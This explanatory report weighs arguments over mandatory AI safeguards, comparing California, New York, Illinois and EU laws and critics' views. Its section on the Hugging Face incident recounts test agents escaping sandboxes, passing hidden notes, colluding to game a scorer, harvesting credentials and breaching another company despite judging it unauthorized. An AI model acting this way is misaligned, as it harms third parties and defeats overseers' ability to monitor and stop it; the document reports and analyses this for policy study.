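# Why researchers and policymakers disagree about whether AI safeguards should be mandatory

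## What AI safeguards are and when they count as mandatory

An AI safeguard is a measure to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. Examples include testing, security, monitoring, outside review and incident reporting. Developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models, already use most of these to some degree. People disagree about whether the law should require developers to use safeguards, and academic researchers, AI company researchers and executives, legislators and governments are each divided among themselves.

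Most of the possible positions on mandatory safeguards can be found within the United States. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who surveyed the field in November 2026, described a federal administration that largely favours voluntary safeguards, members of Congress from both parties with bills for mandatory ones (none has passed), and several states with binding laws. The European Union has had binding rules for large models since August 2025. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate, but according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the plan had no draft bill, threshold or starting date. Companies also disagree. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed legislation. An analysis for the California State Assembly listed Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53, California's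 frontier AI law, and two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "mandatory", which people use both for a duty to post a document on a website and for a power to take a model off the market. A good argument against the power may not apply to the duty.

### The main safeguards

A developer should start with a risk assessment, which describes how a model could contribute to grave harm and specifies in advance which capabilities would be alarming. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for such harm. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level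 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, carried out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage, and it excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. New York and Illinois have since copied this definition almost word for word.

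Testing before release checks the model against that list. Testers give it tasks to find out what it can do, and in adversarial testing they try to make it misbehave, for instance by tricking it into ignoring its restrictions. A company can use a model heavily in-house before releasing it, and the model could evade the company's controls during that time. All three state laws therefore cover internal use as well.

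Protecting model weights means using ordinary cybersecurity to prevent theft of the model itself. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them can run the model, retrain it and remove its restrictions without the developer's knowledge.

With incident reporting, a developer tells an authority when something has gone badly wrong. How much the authority hears depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 has four kinds:

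- access to the weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

California's wording is narrower than it sounds. After OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government health website, the government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, Piper Alderman reports. Under California's wording, an intrusion that injured nobody and caused less damage than the statute's threshold would seem to be reportable only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

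Whistleblower protection covers cases where a company knows of a danger and keeps quiet. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, though the new protection extends only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure probably contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

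In an outside audit, someone other than the developer does the checking. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is useful if readers remember that accountants check whether a company's books are in order, not whether the business is sound. Similarly, testing a model for dangerous abilities is different work from checking that the company followed its procedures, even when the same firm does both.

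The last safeguard is a government authority's power to order a developer to hold back, restrict or withdraw a model.

### A scale from private practice to ban

A safeguard is mandatory when the law requires it and an authority can enforce it with a penalty or an order. There are many safeguards that do and don't meet this definition, and it helps to sort them by degree of compulsion.

1. Private practice. A company tests its models because it chooses to and owes nobody an account of the results. The California Legislature had this in view when it noted, in the findings that open SB 53, that companies do internal research on the effects of their technology and that public trust would gain from access to it.
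2. Public promise. The company announces what it will do and may change its mind. The major developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also a promise of this kind.
3. A promise that an authority can enforce as a deceptive claim. The company is free to promise nothing, but if it promises and lies, it is in trouble. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, whatever the product. SB 53 contains a version specific to AI: a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.
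4. Legal duty to disclose. The company must publish or report certain things whether it likes it or not, as in the main provisions of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.
5. Legal duty to undergo an audit. Illinois's SB 315 is the example.
6. Official power to block. The European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.
7. Ban. The EU's AI Act has a chapter of prohibited practices, social scoring among them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put a ban bill before Congress.

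A duty to disclose counts as a mandatory safeguard, while a rule against deceptive claims leaves safeguards voluntary. Such a rule requires only that any claims a company makes be honest, so the company can comply fully by saying nothing.

The scale ranks rules by the kind of compulsion they involve, which is only a rough guide to how burdensome they are. Requiring every start-up to disclose information could cost more in total than requiring five giants to undergo an audit. A jurisdiction high on the scale also may not have every measure below it. The EU has the power to block, yet the duties listed in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) do not include a yearly outside audit like the one in Illinois.

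### What the four laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and the amendments that set its current form in March 2026. The terms below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law on 6 July 2026 after votes of 110 to 0 and 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. The European Union's rules are older, and *Article 101* sets the maximum fine.

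| Law | Who owes the fullest duties | From when | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | California Legislature |
| RAISE Act | Same as California | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | New York State Senate |
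| SB 315 | Same as California | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status the act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Union |

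SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions), report critical incidents, and make no false statements about risk. Companies that are also above the revenue threshold must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the security of the weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. Their transparency reports must also summarise the risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify, a summary of any assessment of the risk from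 internal use.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, as do its counterparts in New York and Illinois. A start-up with a model above the computing threshold would have to report incidents to California, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so, which makes this legal duty barely mandatory. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it.

New York based its law on California's and tightened it in places. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects, where California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty is $1,000 a day. This requirement resembles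 a licence, but the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons, and nothing in the section lets officials turn a company away because its model is unsafe. The new office in charge, DIGIT, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules, and this may matter more in the long run. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the act takes effect. The amended act has no whistleblower section. New York has added a research centre at Binghamton University which, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks.

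Illinois also requires an independent audit, and is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each year a large developer must hire a third party with experience in frontier model safety to check its compliance. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the company may require the work to be done on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have the power to do their job. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)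 describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That description is fair, but the auditor certifies compliance with the act, and the act's main requirement is that a company follow its own framework. A company that followed an undemanding framework would presumably pass.

The European rules go further than California's, which require a developer to describe its approach to mitigation and follow it. The European Union's *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to "assess and mitigate" the risks. Systemic risk means risk from the most powerful models that could spread widely across the Union. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to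 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

The EU's enforcement powers are also much greater than California's. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand documents, and its *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. Its *Article 93* lets it "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that the European Union's *Article 93* dates to 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine, which for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be capped at €600 million. California's $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company it classes as large and a negligible share for the biggest, although several violations would add up.

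### Two hard cases

SB 53 comes close to requiring only that a company publish its own rules and follow them, so it is debatable whether it counts as mandatory regulation or officially backed self-regulation. For example, a large developer's framework might promise that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. If the company skips the test once, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, so the promise is a legal duty. But if the company rewrites its framework before the release to drop the test, and posts the new version with a justification within 30 days, the release probably doesn't breach the act, which requires a justification but sets no standard for a good one.

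SB 53 requires the companies it covers to have a framework, tell the truth about it, and follow it for as long as it remains in place. How demanding the framework is remains largely the company's choice. Both those who call the law toothless and those who call it compulsion can therefore be partly right.

California's legislators chose this design deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sets out the case for it: companies hold much of the technical expertise, and the technology moves so fast that detailed rules might entrench bad policy. The state therefore lets firms design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify it. The report treats the level of detail required in a framework as still undecided, but there will be little to verify if regulators accept generalities.

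Courts also make it difficult to say when a safeguard is mandatory. Suppose the leading developers all run new AI agents only in a sealed test environment, though no law requires it. One company doesn't, its agent escapes and does damage, and a victim sues for negligence, claiming that the company failed to take reasonable care. The court must decide what reasonable care would have been. Common practice among competent firms in the same trade is obvious evidence, though the court need not treat it as decisive. If the victim wins on that ground, the company must pay damages for ignoring a voluntary standard, and lawyers across the industry will advise their clients to adopt it.

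The state laws leave this route open. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits for breach of the acts themselves, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, but all three laws preserve duties under other law. New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

The standard in this example is still voluntary. No authority could have ordered the company to adopt it beforehand or fined it for refusing. The company paid only because harm occurred, a victim sued, and the victim could prove what caused the harm. A company that expects never to face such a suit can ignore the standard indefinitely, which it could not do with a disclosure duty. The court has created a strong incentive to follow the standard, which is often what people mean when they call industry norms "binding".

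A promise can also become mandatory by official decision. If a European provider in talks with the Commission offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make them binding, after which the provider cannot withdraw them on its own.

### How far apart two supporters of regulation can stand

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited the deployment of any frontier model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul was also willing to sign a law, but she objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The version she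 and the legislators settled on has no such prohibition, and its fines are a tenth of the size. Everyone in that negotiation could claim to favour regulation, even though a conditional ban on deployment is much stricter than a duty to disclose.

Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* reports that earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. SB 53, the final bill, requires neither, so people who wanted those provisions and people who were glad to see them dropped could both support it. Some declared opponents may have been closer to the bill's position than some of its supporters were. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet took the position "oppose unless amended", which is compatible with accepting a milder law.

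Supporters of SB 53 also disagree about whether more legislation should follow it. Ziosi and her co-authors call it a critical first step and write that it should not be the last. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for more legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Someone who backed SB 53 because it went no further than disclosure would have reason to oppose these recommendations.

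## What critics mean when they call the danger absurd or theoretical

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, the academic who proposed it, wanted a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a longer letter.

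The brevity had a cost. The sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability, so people who reject it can be rejecting quite different things. Critics who call the danger absurd, theoretical or a hoax may mean any of these:

- present methods cannot produce a system capable of it;
- it is possible but too far off to worry about;
- nobody has evidence for it;
- the failures people point to are real, but they are ordinary engineering faults;
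- talk of it draws attention away from harms that are happening now.

Most critics hold several of these views at once, though the views can conflict. A critic who blames a failure on bad engineering has accepted that something failed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no evidence of any problem.

### Impossible with present methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-credentialed person to hold that current AI cannot threaten humanity. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* recounts that in 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, a newspaper asked him whether people should be afraid, and he called the idea "complete B.S." *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*, on the Romanian site Ziare.com, summarised his reasoning at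 the time, which compared AI with a house cat. He said that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan, while frontier models had none of these and only predicted the next word of a text. He argued that someone should have the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a cat before anyone worries about controlling machines smarter than people.

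LeCun's second argument, which does not depend on the first, is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans have this drive because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, and that a machine would have it only if someone built it in.

LeCun is still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), who interviewed him for Fortune this autumn in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is building "world models" that he expects to replace language models, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*. So he thinks the abilities AI now lacks can be built. If he succeeds in building them, his argument that AI lacks abilities a cat has will no longer apply, and his case for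 safety will rest on his claim that intelligent systems need not wish to dominate.

Hinton disputes both arguments. Against the first, he has said that a system cannot predict the next word really well without understanding what the text is about. People can argue indefinitely about what counts as understanding, so it is probably more useful to look at what the systems do. An agent is a model set to work on a task with tools and little supervision. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's language models divided up work, kept shared notes on a server that was never meant for them, and spent days breaking into other companies' computers. Their memory was improvised, but memory and planning are two of the four things LeCun said such models lacked. LeCun could answer that software is made of text, and that a system may be very capable with software but helpless in the physical world. That is a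 reasonable answer to a prediction of extinction, but a weaker one to the risk of a large cyberattack without human oversight, which California includes in its definition of catastrophic risk.

Hinton answers the second argument by saying that a machine can seek control without any lust for power. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine has more access and resources and nobody can switch it off, so a capable system may pursue these as means. In a small example from the July incident, OpenAI found that some of its agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and had begun collecting access and passwords because these might be useful to the group. Nobody had built in a drive to do so. This behavior is far from domination, but it is the step that LeCun and Zador thought would not happen by itself.

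### Too far off

Andrew Ng, who helped launch Google's AI research team Google Brain, gave the best-known version of this claim in 2015, when he compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was still dismissive in September 2026, when, according to Asianet Newsable, he called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science" but accepted that AI brings real risks, including cyberattacks. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS the same month that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Taken literally, his statement covers only that year.

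Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a much fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Diffusion is slow (it took decades with electricity), and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies don't hand over critical work to a system they cannot trust. AI gains power over the world as it diffuses, so on this view society will have decades to adjust, and people can stay in charge by ordinary means such as auditing, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out catastrophe, but they call catastrophic misalignment (a system pursuing ends its makers did not intend, with terrible results)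 a speculative risk and object to building policy around it.

In a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI Safety seriously*, Bengio replied that a danger some decades off may still need work now, because nobody can rule out a short timeline and legislation and treaties take years to put in place. Until about 2023, Hinton too thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He then changed his mind and left Google so that he could speak freely.

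Neither reply really addresses the argument from diffusion, which would hold even if the methods advanced quickly. The July incident does bear on it, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage, and no hospital, power company or other customer had adopted it. Slow adoption protects the public from a product, but much less from a system that a developer runs on its own computers with a weak barrier between it and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that they had recommended the kinds of remedies OpenAI then announced, such as tighter isolation and more monitoring.

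### No evidence

Huang's main complaint is that such predictions lack evidence. When Ezra Klein asked him in an interview about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse, he replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He added that the people who make such predictions have a horrible track record. Scribner (2026) reports the exchange in *Enough predictions* and notes that Hinton had conceded much of the point a month earlier, when he told CNN that estimates like his amounted to a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability.

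Huang is right about the number, and Hinton agrees with him. Whether such a guess can guide policy depends on who has to prove what. But someone can lack the evidence for a probability and still have evidence that the mechanism exists, just as a doctor can find a suspicious growth without knowing how likely it is to be harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in some of them, and that experts disagreed about how likely such an outcome was. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

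METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has since documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most of these were presumably minor. They are evidence that agents sometimes act outside their instructions, but they don't show whether that tendency could ever grow into a catastrophe. Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the forecasters' dates, but a weaker reason to doubt the mechanism they describe. The track record also could never include a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

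Donald Trump made the stronger claim that the danger is a hoax, which implies that someone is lying rather than sincerely wrong for lack of evidence. In a series of posts on 14 September 2026, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was that AI would take over and destroy the world, as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports. In the posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he argued that the people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about climate change, and that climate change was a hoax that "never worked out for them". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump put the AI warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

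This argument is weak. The scientific evidence contradicts the premise about climate, and the premise about who is warning doesn't fit Hinton and Bengio, who are known for inventing much of the technology. Even if both premises were true, they would show only that certain people had been wrong before. The accusation about motives doesn't refute the warnings either, because a self-serving warning can still be correct. Trump's actions also don't fully fit the word "hoax". Five days later he announced an "AI Force" and an AI "czar", Hong reports, and he has said that existing criminal and civil law can deal with concerns about AI, which allows for some danger.

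### Ordinary engineering faults: the Hugging Face incident

The claim that AI failures are real but ordinary is the most serious of the five, because the critics who make it accept the facts but dispute what they mean. Ng wants the industry to concentrate on "practical engineering problems". Huang says "safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one". LeCun applied this claim to the best-documented failure so far, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

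OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was testing how well its models could attack software, using 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a specified program and bring back a hidden string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal server that could reach the internet.

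Agents had discovered the weakness during training in May. They learned to leave each other notes on the server and to send internet requests through it. One team at OpenAI saw some of this late that month, but the leaders who handled a server outage in early July did not grasp its importance. Staff closed a known gap and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the notes, and testing resumed. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had found new ways to leave notes and send internet requests.

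*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, found when they examined the events of 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was rather absurd. They had worked out how to forge the proofs within hours, but they wrongly concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would detect a forgery, so they went looking for information on how the scorer worked in order to trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so attacking another company did not improve their scores.

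Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and two days later the company said publicly that its agents were responsible. The agents had obtained limited private data and a large number of credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

LeCun told Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that incidents like this are "totally preventable". A good deal of evidence supports him. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found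 that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's report, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood found that agents only rarely showed signs of intending to deceive humans.

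Those estimates need some discounting because OpenAI made them itself, after the event, when it knew what to look for. METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate how effective the safeguards were, so their findings don't confirm that monitoring would have worked.

LeCun also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is much harder to defend. OpenAI had asked them to attack a particular program. In excerpts OpenAI published, one agent reasons that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continues because of the goal. Another hesitated, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted the word "GO", which it took for permission. Others saw what was happening, called it unethical and declined to take part. Agents with the same kind of assignment acted differently, so the assignment alone can't explain what they did. OpenAI also found that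 unauthorised communication and probing of its systems became more frequent during a training run that fed into the model, a tendency that a better sandbox would have contained but not removed.

OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company called it a "warning shot" and wrote that models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who co-led the outside investigation, called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases, according to Defense One (2026). She wrote on her own behalf that it might be the last such warning. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, went further. Its *'Warning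 shots' for AI* presents the incidents as bearing out arguments that were once theoretical, though it acknowledges that they caused no significant damage.

"Loss of control" means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The agents met the first condition. It is doubtful that they met the second, because OpenAI began shutting down the test runs once it understood what was happening. But being able to shut a system down gives operators control only if they notice when to do it, and for about eleven days nobody with the authority to stop the agents knew there was anything to stop.

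The two readings differ most in what they predict. If LeCun is right, the repairs should largely solve the problem, and developers with sound containment and working monitors should see very few incidents, even as models improve. If the incident was an early form of loss of control, each repair should work only until a more capable model finds the next gap. Incidents would then occur at well-defended companies too, in forms nobody had planned for, and would become harder to detect.

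The events of early July were a crude test of this. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and within days the agents had found others, as the more worried reading predicts. But the engineers making the repairs didn't know about the message board and hadn't turned on the monitors, so LeCun can reasonably say that nobody had yet tried proper engineering. METR's dozens of other incidents don't settle the matter either, because they show that the trouble isn't confined to OpenAI, and LeCun already thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. A fair test would need a year or two of incident records from companies that had made the repairs, and outsiders could run it only if those companies reported their incidents.

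### A distraction from present harms

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social effects of AI, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, responded with two co-authors of their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and overlooked what companies were already doing, such as exploiting the workers who label data, taking other people's writing and images, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. When the Statement on AI Risk followed in May, Gebru objected that some of those raising the alarm had themselves "poured billions of dollars into these companies". *The AI Con* (2025), which Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, likewise treats promises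 that AI will save humanity and predictions that it will destroy it as two versions of the same hype.

The argument's moral premise is that harm to actual people deserves more attention than harm that may never occur. Its empirical premise is that attention is scarce enough for concern about one to crowd out concern about the other. Ng and Huang make arguments of the same form. Ng says that talk of extinction distracts from practical safety work. Huang adds that it also does harm by frightening young people away from college, because they expect AI to take the jobs.

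Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once, and he named misinformation, bias and cyberattacks as urgent alongside extinction. But he gave no evidence against the critics' empirical premise. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi provided some in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In their experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different messages about AI. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern.

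The experiments measured public opinion, but Gebru and Bender were at least as concerned with the attention of lawmakers and funders, which is limited. Lawmakers can address present harms and catastrophic risk together, as the EU's AI Act does by banning social scoring and regulating systemic risk, but they don't always. California's SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't cover a biased hiring system.

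### Whether "theoretical" implies "voluntary"

Even if the sceptics are right about the danger, anyone who concludes that safeguards should be left to the companies must also assume that the law should compel safeguards only against dangers that have already been demonstrated. How much follows from the sceptics being right also depends on which of the five claims they are making.

If present methods cannot produce a machine that takes over, a rule meant only to prevent a takeover is pointless. But SB 53 also covers expert-level help with biological weapons. LeCun's argument about the wish to dominate doesn't apply there, because the malice comes from the person using the model. If the danger is real but decades away, expensive restrictions can wait, but government expertise and a habit of reporting take years to build and would be useful sooner. If evidence is lacking, incident reporting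 is one way to get it. Voluntary disclosure might work as well, but the companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the most reason to keep quiet.

The claim that the danger is an engineering problem may even support mandatory safeguards. Bridges, lifts and aircraft are engineering problems, and the law regulates all of them, mostly by requiring good engineering, so Huang's contrast between an engineering problem and a legal one is false. His argument that existing law already holds companies responsible is better and needs a separate answer. People who agree on what went wrong can also disagree about what follows from it. LeCun and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, both blame OpenAI's management of the July tests rather than the agents. As Perfil's columnist points out, LeCun concludes that there is nothing to fear, while Bessent concludes that companies must answer for what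 happens.

Huang has gone further than most regulators. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes him telling Klein that if the labs insist their products can't be controlled, then "we have to shut the labs down". He presumably meant to challenge the labs' sincerity, but the remark still implies that a grave enough danger would justify the most drastic form of compulsion.

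Gebru and Bender concluded from the distraction argument that the law should do more. In their 2023 statement, they called for regulation that enforces transparency, including a duty to document and disclose training data. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard the catastrophic scenarios as speculative, favor transparency requirements, mandatory reporting of adverse events and whistleblower protection, which overlap heavily with SB 53. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on who may build powerful AI, which they think would concentrate the technology in few hands and leave society more fragile.

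People's views on the danger and on the law therefore combine in all four ways, though one combination is rare.

| | Favours binding rules | Opposes binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Takes extinction or loss of control seriously as a near-term danger | Bernie Sanders, who wrote a bill to ban superintelligence | Sam Altman in May 2025, on government approval before release |
| Does not | Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for a new agency and safety reviews | Donald Trump, who says a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs |

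Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are unreliable and far from human-level intelligence, and he considers extinction unlikely. But in May 2023 he urged a Senate subcommittee to set up an agency for AI and to require a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. He repeated the call for strong regulation in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). He wants regulation because the models are unreliable, and he worries more about mediocre systems that millions of people depend on and criminals can use than about a brilliant one that doesn't exist.

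Altman, the head of OpenAI, doesn't fit neatly into his cell, and his position has changed more than that of anyone else in the table. At the same 2023 hearing he proposed licences for powerful models, and two weeks later he signed the Statement on AI Risk. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. By September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, he was calling for greater safeguards and a slower pace. In 2025 he objected to giving officials the power to block models, which is compatible with accepting a duty to disclose. Prominent people who expect catastrophe and reject every binding rule are hard to find. Someone would most likely take that position because they believed the rules would do more damage than the danger, for instance by giving a less careful rival the lead.

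Sceptics who want to keep safeguards voluntary must also assume that mandatory ones would be expensive. It is reasonable to oppose a licensing system or a ban because the danger is theoretical and the rule would be expensive. That argument is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which costs little and would help to show whether the sceptics are right.

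## How far experts disagree, according to surveys

Almost any view on AI and the law has the support of some distinguished scientist, so quotations are weak evidence of how common each view is. Surveys are better evidence, although about nine in ten of the people invited to the two surveys whose response rates appear below did not reply. Most surveys have asked how dangerous AI is, and only a few have asked what the law should do about it.

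### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is one of the smallest surveys, but it looks most closely at why experts disagree. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the work. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry.

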